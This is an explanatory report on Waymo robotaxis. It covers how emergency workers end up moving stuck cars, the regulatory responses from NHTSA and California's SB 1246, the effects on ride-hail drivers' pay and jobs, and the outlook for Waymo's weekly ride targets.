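A police officer or firefighter usually has to move the car in the first few minutes, because nobody from the company is close enough. That person is doing unpaid work for a private business during an emergency, and may spend some of the time on hold. In 2026 California passed a law that requires robotaxi companies to send their own technicians and lets cities fine them, but the fines apply only when a car has obstructed emergency workers for more than 30 minutes.

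Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars, according to Briefly's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. She didn't think the arrangement could last.

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six such cases. In August 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and the highway patrol had drivers turn around on the freeway, but a Waymo there couldn't. A Waymo employee called 911 and asked for officers to drive the car away and find its passenger another ride. An officer spent about 30 minutes taking the car to a park-and-ride lot, according to Machine Herald's (2026) summary of the investigation. The summary also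 mentions a Waymo that drove into a crime scene in Atlanta and one that an officer had to drive out of an intersection in Nashville.

### How an officer or firefighter moves the car

San Francisco's transport agency and its police, fire and emergency departments described the city's procedure to state regulators in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Firefighters first try hand signals. If the car doesn't respond, one of them talks to Waymo's staff through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. The staff try to get the car to move itself. If that fails, they can release it to the firefighter, who gets in and drives it out of the way.

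Firefighters can also scan a QR code on the car to report the problem. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said, "It does work at times, but other times, it doesn't." He also described fire engines meeting a Waymo nose to nose. The car stops when it detects the siren, which is the wrong response if the engine has no room to go around.

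Dispatchers have a separate hotline, and San Francisco has measured how well it worked on two days in 2025. On June 8, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes but got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. During the power cut that December, they made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, an average of five minutes each, and spent most of that time on hold. Both days put unusual strain on the hotline, so ordinary calls may be much faster.

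Waymo's roadside crews can be slow to arrive during a power cut. In the recent one, a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance that the city had sent out at 5:14 p.m. by 40 minutes. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when the crew would arrive.

Waymo's crews probably still retrieved most of the stranded cars on the night of the blackout. The city calculates that as many as 64 stops required someone to retrieve the car, and it documented emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents. It considers four a serious undercount, since firefighters had more urgent work than reporting these incidents.

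### Training for emergency workers

Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person at over 150 agencies, up from 2,500 workers in the summer of 2023. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, worked with Waymo to create an online course that also covers tow-truck operators (GHSA, 2025). But new cities have prepared unevenly. The Texas Tribune reported that San Antonio's police and firefighters had training and a quick-reference guide when Waymo began service there, while Dallas, where service began the same day, was still working out its procedures in March 2026.

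San Francisco's objection to the training goes back to a 2023 state hearing. In *CPUC Status Conference*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) argued on behalf of the city's fire, police and transport departments that the training didn't address the problems crews were having. They wanted better training for the cars and the remote staff. They pointed out that a traffic officer controlling a busy intersection can't safely leave it to discuss one vehicle with a remote worker.

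Police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco also complained to PERF, a police research group, that each company has its own vehicles and procedures. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants one method for disabling any robotaxi, opening its doors and contacting the company's staff. He says firefighters on a four-minute drive to an emergency aren't going to look up which company's car they are dealing with. This seems the easiest of the cities' requests to grant, because it requires agreement between companies but no advance in driving software.

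### San Francisco's incident reports

San Francisco's fire officers have written reports about robotaxis since at least April 2022. One of the first, the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2022), describes how a fire engine responding to a call at about 4 a.m. came up behind a stopped garbage truck. A driverless Cruise car approached in the opposite lane and stopped beside the truck, blocking the only gap. The engine was stuck until the garbage truck's driver intervened.

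By August 2023 the department had about 55 reports for that year on Cruise and Waymo cars combined, most of them written since May. Mission Local (2023) noted that in June the department stopped calling them "unusual occurrences" and renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Some cars drove through emergency tape and others blocked firehouse driveways. Connecticut Public (2023) described a Waymo that crept toward a charged fire hose until police managed to put it in park. "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," said Jeanine Nicholson, then the fire chief.

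In July 2026 Elias said there were 31 internal reports. He didn't give dates, but the count can't include any from 2023. The table treats it as covering Waymo's cars from April 2025 through June 2026. The mileages are rough estimates from ride counts. Those for 2023 are based on the assumptions that Cruise drove twice as far as Waymo and that both companies drove only in San Francisco, which makes the early rate look better than it was. Those for the later period are based on the assumption that a third to a half of Waymo's California miles were in the city.

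| | January to early August 2023 | April 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Cruise and Waymo | Waymo |
| Fire department reports | About 55 | 31 |
| Reports per month | About 8 | About 2 |
| Driverless miles in the city | At most 7.5 million | 33 to 50 million |
| Reports per million miles | At least 7 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

On these assumptions, the rate per mile fell by at least 85%. The number of reports per month also fell, even though the cars drove far more. Part of the drop may come from less thorough reporting. In the summer of 2023 the city was trying to persuade state regulators not to let Cruise and Waymo expand, which gave officers a good reason to document every incident. Cruise has also left the streets, and the 2023 count doesn't show how many of the problems were Waymo's. Still, reporting habits would have to have changed enormously to explain the whole drop.

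The reports are also rare compared with the department's workload of about 507 calls on an average day, or 230,000 over 15 months. Officers wrote about one robotaxi report for every 7,500 calls. But the risk is higher on some days than others. On the day of the power cut alone, Waymos got in the way of three fire department responses, while the department was getting 58% more calls than usual and had fewer crews to spare.

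### Passengers who won't wake up

A robotaxi can take up emergency workers' time even when it isn't blocking anyone. When a passenger doesn't get out at the end of a trip, a Waymo worker tries to wake them through the car's speakers and checks the cabin cameras. If the passenger still doesn't wake up, the worker calls 911. Austin's crews refer to these calls as "sleepers". One Los Angeles passenger slept for nearly an hour after a six-minute ride and woke up when firefighters opened the door.

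Sleeping passengers prompted 99 emergency calls in Austin during Waymo's first nine months there, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, and about 3% ended with a trip to the hospital. Roger Patterson, the city's EMS commander, called them "very resource-heavy", because dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack if the remote worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such calls in 2025, but San Francisco wouldn't give its own figure.

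A taxi driver would have shaken awake all but about three of the 99 passengers (3 percent), but might also have assumed that all 99 were drunk. Waymo is right to call emergency services when it can't tell whether a passenger needs help. It could reduce the number of full emergency responses by making sure its staff can see whether a passenger is breathing.

### Is the public subsidizing Waymo?

Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who criticized Waymo's handling of the power cut, says local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. He argues that if someone else will deal with a stuck car, the company has less reason to prevent the problem or pay for its own crews. Conklin (2026) made a related point in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for California's league of cities in August, before the new law passed. At the time, nothing required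 a robotaxi company to send anyone to the scene when its car crashed or blocked a road.

Waymo's supporters answer that the cars crash less than human drivers, and so save emergency workers more trouble than they cause. By a rough estimate from the San Francisco figures, each million miles of Waymo driving in the city prevents between 0.6 and 6 injury crashes. The low estimate is based on the insurance institute's benchmark for human drivers, and the high one on Waymo's. Each million miles also leads to up to one report of a blocked or hindered fire crew and, if San Francisco's figure of 250 is right, about ten sleeper calls.

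Waymo may well create more calls for San Francisco's emergency services than it prevents, but it probably doesn't cause more harm than it prevents. A crash with injuries ties up more responders for longer than a sleeping passenger does. The comparison also leaves out 911 calls that human taxi drivers make about their own passengers, and crashes that people would have caused by driving home drunk. "Massively" seems too strong for the cost of the known incidents, though Smith's point about incentives doesn't depend on the amount.

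Waymo has also pointed to how often its cars get this right. In response to federal criticism in July 2026, a spokesperson said that its cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California, according to Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*. Most of those encounters are presumably simple, such as pulling over for a passing ambulance. But even if only one in 10,000 ended with a blocked crew, California would still have five blocked crews a week.

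Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns for safer roads, saw progress in the way the Austin blockage ended. He told the Tribune that four years earlier, police officers had no system for getting into such a car and moving it. But Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, said the last thing he would want during an emergency at a school was a driverless car blocking the ambulances.

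### Zones, crews and manual controls

The simplest remedy is to keep the cars away with emergency zones like those in California's 2026 rules. San Francisco asked in 2023 for zones that could be set up faster, and it was sending companies "avoid the area" messages long before the rules required them to respond.

However, a zone does little about a car that is already stuck. On the day of the power cut, dispatchers sent messages about a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo still blocked a fire unit there. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was on hold ten minutes later. California's two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to the car, which a car in a traffic jam may not be able to follow. Zones should work best at keeping more cars from adding to a blockage.

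Company crews can clear a car that won't move at all, but they will rarely arrive in time to help the first ambulance. An early version of California's bill would have required technicians to be able to respond within ten minutes. At 15 mph, a crew covers two and a half miles in that time, so Waymo would need crews waiting every few miles across its service area. Even then, the fire department would usually arrive first. Its first unit reached the burning substation two minutes after dispatch and the fire near Grant Avenue after four. Nicholson and colleagues told regulators that a fire can double in size in one minute.

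Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ten-minute rule ignored geography and traffic. The libertarian think tank also opposed a requirement in the same version of the bill for one remote worker per three vehicles. It had a good case against that ratio, which would require 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo had been using 70, and most of the 1,000 would have nothing to do on a normal day.

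Crews are more useful after the first few minutes, because they free the officer who would otherwise wait with the car. They are also the only option when a car can't be driven. On July 4, 2026, several Waymos in San Francisco ran out of battery power in holiday traffic and had to wait for tow trucks.

A firefighter at the scene can move a Waymo because it has a steering wheel and pedals, but only after reaching the company's staff. In Austin, the officer needed almost a minute with them to switch off the driving system. A control that worked without a call would have saved much of that minute, and far more time during the power cut, when the call itself caused the delay. Other people might learn to use the control on cars with passengers inside, though requiring a code from dispatchers would reduce that risk. A manual control would still take a firefighter away from the fire, and it wouldn't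 help with a vehicle that has no steering wheel, such as Zoox's.

This would all matter less if the cars reliably followed hand signals. This is the only remedy that returns the job of moving a stuck car to Waymo without adding a delay, but it is also the hardest to deliver by a deadline.

### What NHTSA demanded in July 2026

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, sent driverless-car companies a letter describing cars that had blocked ambulances, driven into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He wrote that a vehicle unable to deal safely with emergency workers "is a danger to the general public" (NHTSA, 2026). He also used the term "functional insufficiency", which engineers use when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. That description rules out treating each incident as a software glitch.

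NHTSA's demand was mild. In its letter, the agency said only that it would schedule meetings by the end of July "to hear your solutions", though news reports described that date as a deadline for companies to explain their fixes. It set no standard for how long a car may block an ambulance and asked for no data. It named no penalty, but reminded companies that it will use its enforcement powers on those that don't address serious safety concerns. The letter didn't name Waymo, though Axios thought the company was unmistakably the target. A week later, NHTSA had not opened the kind of investigation it often begins over similar problems.

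Morrison noted that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews face fines and even jail. NHTSA can't do that to a robotaxi company, though it can press for a recall or write a rule. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, mentions the agency's planned performance standards in a list that is mostly rules it is relaxing. Later in July, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards that would, "on paper", stop robotaxis from blocking emergency workers.

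### California's new fines

Local officials had been asking the state to do more. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* reported that Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary after the Fourth of July jams. Earlier that month, though, he had said that the companies had improved and were "always working with us". San Diego's council called for more safeguards in September (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

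The state responded with Senate Bill 1246, by Dave Cortese, a Democrat from San José. In *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, published by his office, he argued that emergency workers "cannot be left waiting on hold". The Senate had passed the bill 27 to 9, and it was law by the start of October. The union SEIU 1021, in *SB 1246 advances*, welcomed the power it gives cities to impose fines.

The bill's main duties for companies begin in 2028. According to its digest, published by CalMatters, a company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it may need at once, and it must immediately dispatch a local technician when an emergency official asks for one or when it learns of a crash. The first duty directly addresses what went wrong in the power cut. The second sets no deadline for the technician to arrive, which avoids the problems of the ten-minute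 rule but leaves an ambulance crew with no assurance of how long it will wait.

The bill also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a license valid in California. That may not change much for Waymo, which says its staff in the Philippines give advice and don't drive.

Cities can fine a company up to $10,000 when its vehicle obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Nearly all the incidents described here fall below that threshold, including the one in Austin, where the car blocked its street for under three minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would probably have qualified. In 2023, a human driver in California who failed to yield to a fire engine faced a $490 fine and a point on their license, however brief the delay.

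The fines alone are also too small to justify the cost of better service. At $40 an hour, keeping one roadside worker on duty around the clock costs about $350,000 a year, as much as 35 maximum fines. San Francisco's fire department wrote only 31 reports in what was probably more than a year, and few of those blockages could have lasted half an hour. The duty to send technicians will change Waymo's staffing more than the threat of a fine will.

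San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan has proposed charging companies for shorter delays too. In July the city attorney was drafting Chan's plan for a "cost recovery fee", which a company would pay when its car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. A fee for blocking a fire engine would be fair, since the city bears a cost that the company could have prevented. Charging for false reports would be riskier, because it would give Waymo a reason to wait longer before calling 911 about a passenger who won't wake up.

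## What do robotaxis do to the work of human ride-hail drivers?

Waymo takes about 15% of what customers spend on ride-hail in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and drivers in cities with robotaxis were completing fewer trips per hour by late 2025. It is harder to tell whether they earn less as a result, because fuel prices, the number of drivers and the platforms' pay decisions also changed while Waymo was growing. San Francisco's drivers earned 16% more per quarter in the spring of 2026 than two years earlier, while drivers in Los Angeles were working and earning less.

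### How much of the market Waymo has taken

Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard. Uber and Lyft together give 300 to 320 million rides a year in the state, or 25 to 27 million a month, according to CPUC figures cited by Donnelly (2025) in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*. Waymo's share of the three companies' rides is therefore between 5% and 6%. The Uber and Lyft total is rough and about a year old, but if it were off by a fifth, Waymo's share would still be between about 4.5% and 7%.

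That statewide share includes many places where Waymo doesn't run. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports shares for individual cities, calculated by YipitData, a firm that estimates sales from customers' emailed receipts. In June 2026, Waymo had 15% of gross bookings (the total amount customers pay) in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix. Its recent monthly highs were 16% in San Francisco, 17% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. Because Waymo charges more than Uber or Lyft, its share of rides is probably a little lower, perhaps 13% where its share of spending is 15%.

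A year earlier, The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) gave a YipitData estimate of 27% for San Francisco. The estimate has since fallen by nearly half, probably because it follows Waymo's service area, which used to cover little more than the city and now includes suburbs where fewer people use Waymo. The company almost certainly hasn't lost that much of its share, since its California rides rose by about three-quarters between April 2025 and June 2026.

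Uber and Lyft both lost share of San Francisco ride-hail spending as Waymo grew. Uber's share fell from 63% at the end of 2023 to less than 55% in January 2025, and Lyft's fell from 35% to 31%, according to card spending data in Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025*. By April 2025 Waymo had overtaken Lyft in the city, according to Underscore SF's *In San Francisco, Waymo has now bested Lyft*. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer trips for drivers, because if total spending had grown by about 14% over those 13 months, Uber and Lyft's combined sales would have stayed the same.

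Most American drivers don't compete with robotaxis. Mark Giarelli, a stock analyst at Morningstar, told KQED that driverless cars were making less than 1% of trips nationally. He expects them to make about half of ride-hail trips in the United States and Canada within ten years.

### Fares and waiting times

Waymo has gained these customers without low fares. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* cites average Bay Area fares of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, using data from Obi, a price-comparison app. Waymo was closing the gap with both on price and wait times. Tesla's service was the cheapest of the four but had much longer waits.

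Tips narrow the price gap further, because a Waymo has no driver to tip. With a $2.22 tip, the average Uber ride costs as much as the average Waymo ride. The average Lyft ride does with a $4.22 tip. So a customer who normally tips 15% pays slightly more for an Uber than for a Waymo.

Waymo may also have held down what Uber and Lyft charge. Uber's average price rose 14.2% nationally in two years, according to *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* by Gridwise, which makes an app that drivers use to track their earnings. But in San Francisco, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* shows that the median price of a trip with a human driver was $16.95 in the second quarter of both 2024 and 2026.

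Waymo has also begun to compete for the most frequent riders. Another edition of The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* describes Waymo Premier, an invitation-only membership that costs $29.99 a month in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Members get priority pickups and 10% back in credit. Uber's $9.99 monthly membership has 50 million members, who account for about half of Uber's bookings, so drivers would lose many trips if Uber lost even a small number of them.

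### One hour of a driver's work

A robotaxi ride takes a trip away from a human driver only if the passenger would otherwise have ordered an Uber or Lyft. Some passengers would have taken a bus, driven their own car or stayed at home. Waymo says it built Premier for commuters who use robotaxis instead of owning a car. If many people give up their cars, they will also need rides that Waymo can't provide, which could bring human drivers more business.

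YipitData has studied whether people take more rides in total once they start using Waymo. It followed two groups of established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix: those who first used Waymo's app in the second half of 2025 and those who never used it. For each group, it compared combined Uber, Lyft and Waymo rides in the first half of 2025 with those in the first half of 2026. The new Waymo users were unusually heavy riders who had chosen to try it, so a difference between the groups wouldn't prove that Waymo caused it.

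An example can show how losing requests affects a driver's earnings. Drivers nationally averaged $15.78 in gross pay per trip in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise. This example assumes that each trip takes 25 minutes, including the drive to the pickup, that the driver then waits 10 minutes for the next request, and that fuel, wear and other car costs come to $4 a trip. The driver therefore completes one trip every 35 minutes, or 1.71 an hour.

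| Situation | Trips per hour | Wait between trips | Gross pay per hour | Pay after car costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robotaxis | 1.71 | 10 minutes | $27.05 | $20.19 |
| 10% fewer requests, same number of drivers | 1.54 | 14 minutes | $24.35 | $18.17 |
| 10% fewer requests, and pay per trip falls 5% | 1.54 | 14 minutes | $23.13 | $16.96 |
| 10% fewer requests, and drivers work 10% fewer hours in total | 1.71 | 10 minutes | $27.05 | $20.19 |

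Losing 10% of requests makes the wait between trips almost 40% longer, because the time those trips would have taken becomes unpaid waiting. This may be why drivers often notice longer waits before they can identify a drop in pay. A cut in pay per trip lowers a driver's earnings after expenses by a larger percentage than the cut itself, since the car costs the same to run. Here, a 5% cut on top of the lost requests brings the driver's total loss to 16%.

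In the last row, hourly pay doesn't change. Most people with a suitable car can start driving for Uber or Lyft, and they can stop at any time. When pay drops, some leave or drive less, and those who stay share the remaining requests. Hourly pay can recover completely even though drivers as a group have lost a tenth of their work, so a study that looks only at hourly pay would miss that loss.

### What happened in five cities

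Most of the measured evidence comes from Gridwise, which has compared cities with robotaxis to the country as a whole. The table shows Gridwise's figures alongside Waymo's share of spending. The platform fee rate is the part of the customer's price that Uber or Lyft keeps.

| City | Change in hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Change in platform fee rate, second quarter of 2024 to 2026 | Waymo's share of spending, June 2026 |
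|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −46.3% | 15% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.3% | 15% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −12.9% | 16% |
| Austin | −5.3% | −18.4% | No estimate |
| Atlanta | Not in the comparison | −28.7% | No estimate |
| United States | +1.0% | +6.9% (outside the five cities) | — |

The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports that hourly pay fell in all four cities while rising slightly nationwide, but the size of the decline doesn't match the size of Waymo's service. Phoenix, where Waymo had been open to the public for almost five years, had the smallest drop. Austin had the second largest, although Waymo had been carrying passengers there for only four months with a little over 100 cars. At 20 rides a day each, those cars could have taken about 2,000 trips a day in a metropolitan area of more than two million people, so something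 other than Waymo must have lowered pay in Austin.

One possible explanation is a surplus of drivers. The Rideshare Guy notes that Uber and Lyft were also cutting bonuses, which is easier when plenty of people want to drive. Underscore SF similarly says that the number of Bay Area drivers grew during and after the pandemic, as Waymo was expanding.

Gridwise Analytics (2026) extended the comparison to the end of 2025 and added Atlanta. Gross hourly pay fell in three of the five cities while it rose nationally. Quartz reported that drivers in the five cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the fourth quarter. That was nearly twice the national decline, so about half of it was probably unrelated to robotaxis. The other half, roughly 2.5%, would cost the driver in the worked example about 50 cents an hour.

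A 2.5% loss in drivers' trips per hour is small given that Waymo has about an eighth of the rides in three of the five cities. This may be partly because many Waymo rides were new trips, or because the whole market was growing. Drivers may also have already left, and their lost income wouldn't appear in a figure for trips per hour.

By the second quarter of 2026, conditions for drivers had changed most in San Francisco. The median platform fee there had fallen from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip in two years, while customers paid the same price. Gridwise found that drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16%. If drivers received the full $1.46 reduction, their pay per trip would have risen by around 10%, which would explain most of the increase.

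Uber and Lyft probably gave up part of their fee because of Waymo. Raising fares would have sent more customers to Waymo, and cutting drivers' pay would have meant longer waits for a car. If Waymo was the reason, its competition helped the drivers who stayed. Pay in the five cities also shifted toward bonuses, which rose on average from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip. Incentives, which Gridwise counts separately, fell from $0.41 to $0.18, so the two together rose by 70 cents a trip.

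The 16% could also overstate the gain. If people who drove a few evenings a week quit first, the average for those who remained would rise even if nobody earned more. Drivers who use an earnings app probably work longer hours than most.

In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, which also uses Gridwise's data. Waymo has the same share of spending in both cities, but the platforms' fee rate in Los Angeles fell by only 3.3%. The comparison shows that Waymo's share alone doesn't determine what drivers earn, but two cities are too few to prove that the platforms' fees caused the difference.

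Gridwise says its comparison of market trends can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other factors. Its earnings figures also leave out drivers' costs. Gas prices rose almost 40% after the war with Iran began, according to The Rideshare Guy, and the platforms hadn't brought back the fuel surcharge they once added to fares. If fuel accounts for $1.50 of the $4 trip cost in the worked example, that increase reduces the driver's net earnings by about $1 an hour, half the loss from a 10% drop in requests.

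Drivers have complaints that predate Waymo or have little to do with it. California drivers organizing a union in June 2026 cited low pay, gas prices and the difficulty of finding out how the apps calculate their pay (Buhl, 2026, *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*). The Rideshare Guy reported on a study that found Uber keeping more than half the fare in some cities. That is far above Gridwise's median fee rates, so the study and Gridwise probably calculate the platform's share differently.

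According to Darth Sahara, Wharton professor Gad Allon and AI Now Institute researcher Katie Wells told Business Insider that the direction of automation is visible but that measuring its present effect requires more detailed data. Uber and Lyft have records of drivers' trips, hours, waiting time and net pay on the streets Waymo serves, but public sources don't show them.

### Sharing an app with Waymo

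In Austin and Atlanta, where customers book Waymos through Uber, Uber decides whether a request goes to a Waymo or a human driver, so it has some control over how much work drivers lose. UCLA Anderson Review describes research suggesting that driverless cars on a platform won't necessarily harm drivers, and might benefit them, depending on how the platform assigns rides.

Uber has a reason to be careful with those assignments. A fixed fleet of robotaxis can cover the steady demand of an ordinary afternoon, but on a Saturday night Uber also needs thousands of human drivers. If it gives robotaxis too many of the easy trips during the week, fewer drivers will be available on the weekend. Waymo has no human drivers to retain on its own app, so it can take as many trips as its cars can handle.

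That arrangement is ending. Waymo left Uber's app in Phoenix in June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*). Under plans made public the next month, Waymo will launch its own app in the other two cities, Austin and Atlanta, in January 2028 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has called the present arrangement a "crapshoot" because a customer who wants a Waymo may get a human driver instead (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly*).

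The change will have opposing effects on drivers in Austin and Atlanta. Customers who don't mind what kind of car they get will stay with Uber, and human drivers could get the requests that now go to Waymos. Customers who prefer a Waymo will stop using Uber's app, and Uber's drivers will lose the trips they now get from them when no Waymo is nearby. Many customers will probably switch, judging by San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo sells rides through its own app.

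Popa notes that both companies will be free to pursue competing robotaxi strategies, so Uber could also replace Waymo's cars with another company's driverless cars rather than with human drivers. Uber's drivers would then compete with two robotaxi fleets, one on Uber's platform and one outside it.

Lyft's deal in Nashville involves it more in the daily running of the service. Its fleet company, Flexdrive, helps maintain the cars and run the depot, according to Sacra's *Waymo leverages Uber Lyft demand*. Customers book through Waymo's app at first, and Lyft's app is due to offer Waymo rides later. Lyft therefore earns money from the cars even when its own drivers lose trips to them.

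Uber and Lyft will probably keep using human drivers for years. Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) describes research that found their model more profitable and adaptable than Waymo's for now. Drivers supply their own cars and go home when business is slow, while Waymo pays for its cars even when no one needs them. According to the same research, more driverless cars could increase congestion and waiting times.

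### Jobs at the depots

Robotaxis still need people to clean, charge and inspect them. Waymo and Lyft planned to open a second Nashville depot in October 2026, with former ride-hail drivers making up half its workforce (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*). The 80,000-square-foot depot would be Waymo's largest yet but would employ only about 70 people full-time.

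Two former Lyft drivers told Business Insider that they preferred working at the Nashville depot to driving. Chauncy Thompson liked the consistent hours. Jonathan Baines, who had driven for more than a decade, missed talking to passengers but liked the depot work better and saw a future in it. Lyft arranged the interviews, so less satisfied workers may not have been asked. A depot worker gives a much less flattering account in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), in which cleaners find worse things than human feces in the back seat.

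The number of jobs matters more than whether people like them. A Waymo that gives 20 rides a day gives 140 a week, which would take a person about 82 hours at 1.71 trips an hour, so each car does the work of two full-time drivers. If a depot with 70 employees served only 35 cars, those cars would do the work of 70 full-time drivers, as many as the depot employs, and a building that size can surely serve many more. If it served 200 cars, they would do the work of about 400 full-time drivers, while the new jobs would number about 90, including a share of Waymo's remote assistance staff.

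Even if half of the 200 cars' rides would not otherwise have been Uber or Lyft trips, the cars would still replace twice as many jobs as they created. The estimate leaves out jobs in engineering, mapping and management, but few of those are in Nashville and few drivers could move straight into them. Quartz points out that a driver in Phoenix spends her earnings on rent and meals there, while a robotaxi company can send much of its income elsewhere.

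Waymo has so far displaced at most a modest amount of human drivers' work. If all 500,000 of its weekly rides in March 2026 had replaced trips with human drivers, those drivers would have lost about 290,000 hours of work a week, equal to 7,300 full-time jobs. The loss would have affected more than 7,300 people, because many drive part-time. Giarelli's forecast implies a far larger change. If robotaxis took half of California's present ride-hail trips, they would replace more than 40,000 full-time jobs in that state alone.

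### What drivers and unions propose

Drivers in Atlanta have made the most specific demands. In July they rallied and circulated a petition for regulation of Waymo, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). In August the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union told city council members that its drivers had lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo arrived. Landymore (2026), in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, reports that the union hadn't collected hard data and relied on complaints and screenshots of earnings shared in a drivers' group chat. The complaints fit the worked example, but drivers would make the same complaints if too many people were driving.

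The union wants a fee of 50 cents to a dollar on each robotaxi ride, to pay for job training and other help for drivers who leave the trade. Liza Ramsey, who presented the plan, said that "if corporations profit from replacing human workers with automation," they should contribute to those workers' next opportunity. The principle is reasonable and the fee is small, at most about 5% of a typical Waymo fare in San Francisco.

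The fee is probably too small to help drivers much. Atlanta had a little over 200 Waymos in September. If each gave 20 rides a day, the fee would raise between $730,000 and $1.5 million a year. If the cars had replaced 400 full-time drivers, the fund would have $1,800 to $3,700 a year for each driver, enough for a short course but not for months of lost income. Miami couldn't charge such a fee because of Florida's ban on local charges.

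The union also wants to bar robotaxis from picking up passengers at Hartsfield-Jackson airport, which has long been a dependable source of fares. A ban would protect some of drivers' best trips immediately, while a fund would take time to build up. But travelers would have fewer rides to choose from, and drivers would still face the same competition everywhere else in the city.

Among national unions, the Transport Workers Union has fought to keep driverless taxis out of New York, and the Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers among others, have campaigned for laws that require a human operator in the vehicle. Such a rule would save jobs mainly by keeping robotaxis away, since a robotaxi staffed around the clock would require twice as many hours of work as a human-driven car to give the same number of rides. If Waymo's safety record holds, the rule would also keep out a service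 with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Guaranteed pay is another option, and its effects depend on whether the platform can limit the number of drivers. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) simulated a small market with different minimum-pay rules but no robotaxis. Without any rule, 85 drivers earned €12.50 an hour. Under the strictest rule, if the platform could turn drivers away, hourly income rose to €15.30, but only 65 drivers had work and the number of passengers fell from 866 to 630. When the platform had to accept every driver, 175 people drove for €14.20 an hour, and the platform lost €2,400 a day.

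Robotaxis would make that choice harder. If Uber has to pay drivers more, it can raise fares to cover the cost, but that would make Waymo cheaper by comparison, and the two companies' fares in San Francisco are only $2.22 apart. A pay floor funded by higher fares could therefore speed up the replacement of the drivers it is meant to protect.

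## Can Waymo reach one million rides a week by the end of 2026?

Waymo will almost certainly not reach one million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its latest national figure is the 500,000 weekly rides it announced in March, and California's trip reports suggest the actual national total was about 575,000 in September. Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars in November. Each would have to complete about 32 rides a day to reach a million a week, and Waymo's cars have been averaging around 20.

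### The goal and what Waymo has said since

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, announced the goal in October 2025 at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference. She repeated it on Bloomberg Television in February 2026, saying Waymo would pass one million paid weekly rides in the United States by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal. That wording excludes free rides and any rides in London or Tokyo, where Waymo also plans to open.

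Even then, Waymo was giving only about 400,000 rides a week. To reach the goal, weekly rides had to grow by about 9% a month through December, up from about 5% a month since the previous April.

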